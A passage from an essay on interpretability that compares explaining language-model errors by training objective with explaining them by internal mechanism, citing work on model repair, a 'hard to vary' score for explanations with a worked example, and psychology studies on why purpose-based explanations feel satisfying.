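The third row is impressive because training on the pattern alone repaired much of the behaviour. The last row shows that the explanation is incomplete, because copying in a better pattern should have fixed the behaviour if the untidy pattern were the whole problem. Training on the pattern must have changed something else that helps. The line-break results also suggest that a tidier pattern isn't always better. An ideal helix accounted for 93% of the variation in the copy trained on the pattern and 73% in the copy trained on answers, but the copy trained on answers made smaller errors.

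For these two tasks, the usual method needed no knowledge of the mechanism and did about as well as Todd and colleagues' method, or better. They expect theirs to be more useful where correct answers are scarce. They note that most errors involved long lines and large numbers of months, which are probably rare in training text. Researchers can therefore use the objective and the training text to guess where a model needs repair, and use the mechanism to guess what to change.

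Looking inside a network doesn't automatically settle which explanation is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research groups that gave incompatible accounts of the same model, both of which seemed valid. They recommend explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change improves the score

$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. Suppose an explanation gives the data a probability of 1 in 1,024, or −10 as a logarithm to base 2. An extra assumption that adds 5 bits of complexity raises the probability to 1 in 4, or −2. The score rises by 3, so the original explanation was easy to vary.

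The bluebird researchers' idea that females might be scarce was such an assumption. The formula uses only data that researchers already have, so it could even favour this assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also value explanations that succeed on new observations. Both mechanistic explanations and explanations by objective can pass that test. Coda-Forno and colleagues, for instance, could rule out rival explanations of the reversal curse by hiding different words in training, without tracing a circuit.

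### Why explanations by purpose are satisfying

In 2006, the psychologists Tania Lombrozo and Susan Carey found that people tend to accept a purpose as the explanation for a trait when they think the purpose helped bring the trait about. That is a sensible standard, and many explanations by training objective meet it, because the objective shaped the model.

In 2018, Emily Liquin and Lombrozo found that people also judge these explanations by how well a trait's form seems to fit its function, and that they pay less attention to mechanism when they know the function. This could make an explanation by objective feel complete too soon. When a model writes "changed" for "chanted", it looks like a machine built to produce likely text, so a reader may not ask whether it copied a letter instead. Herbert Spencer's mistaken explanation of the ridges on our fingers had the same appeal.
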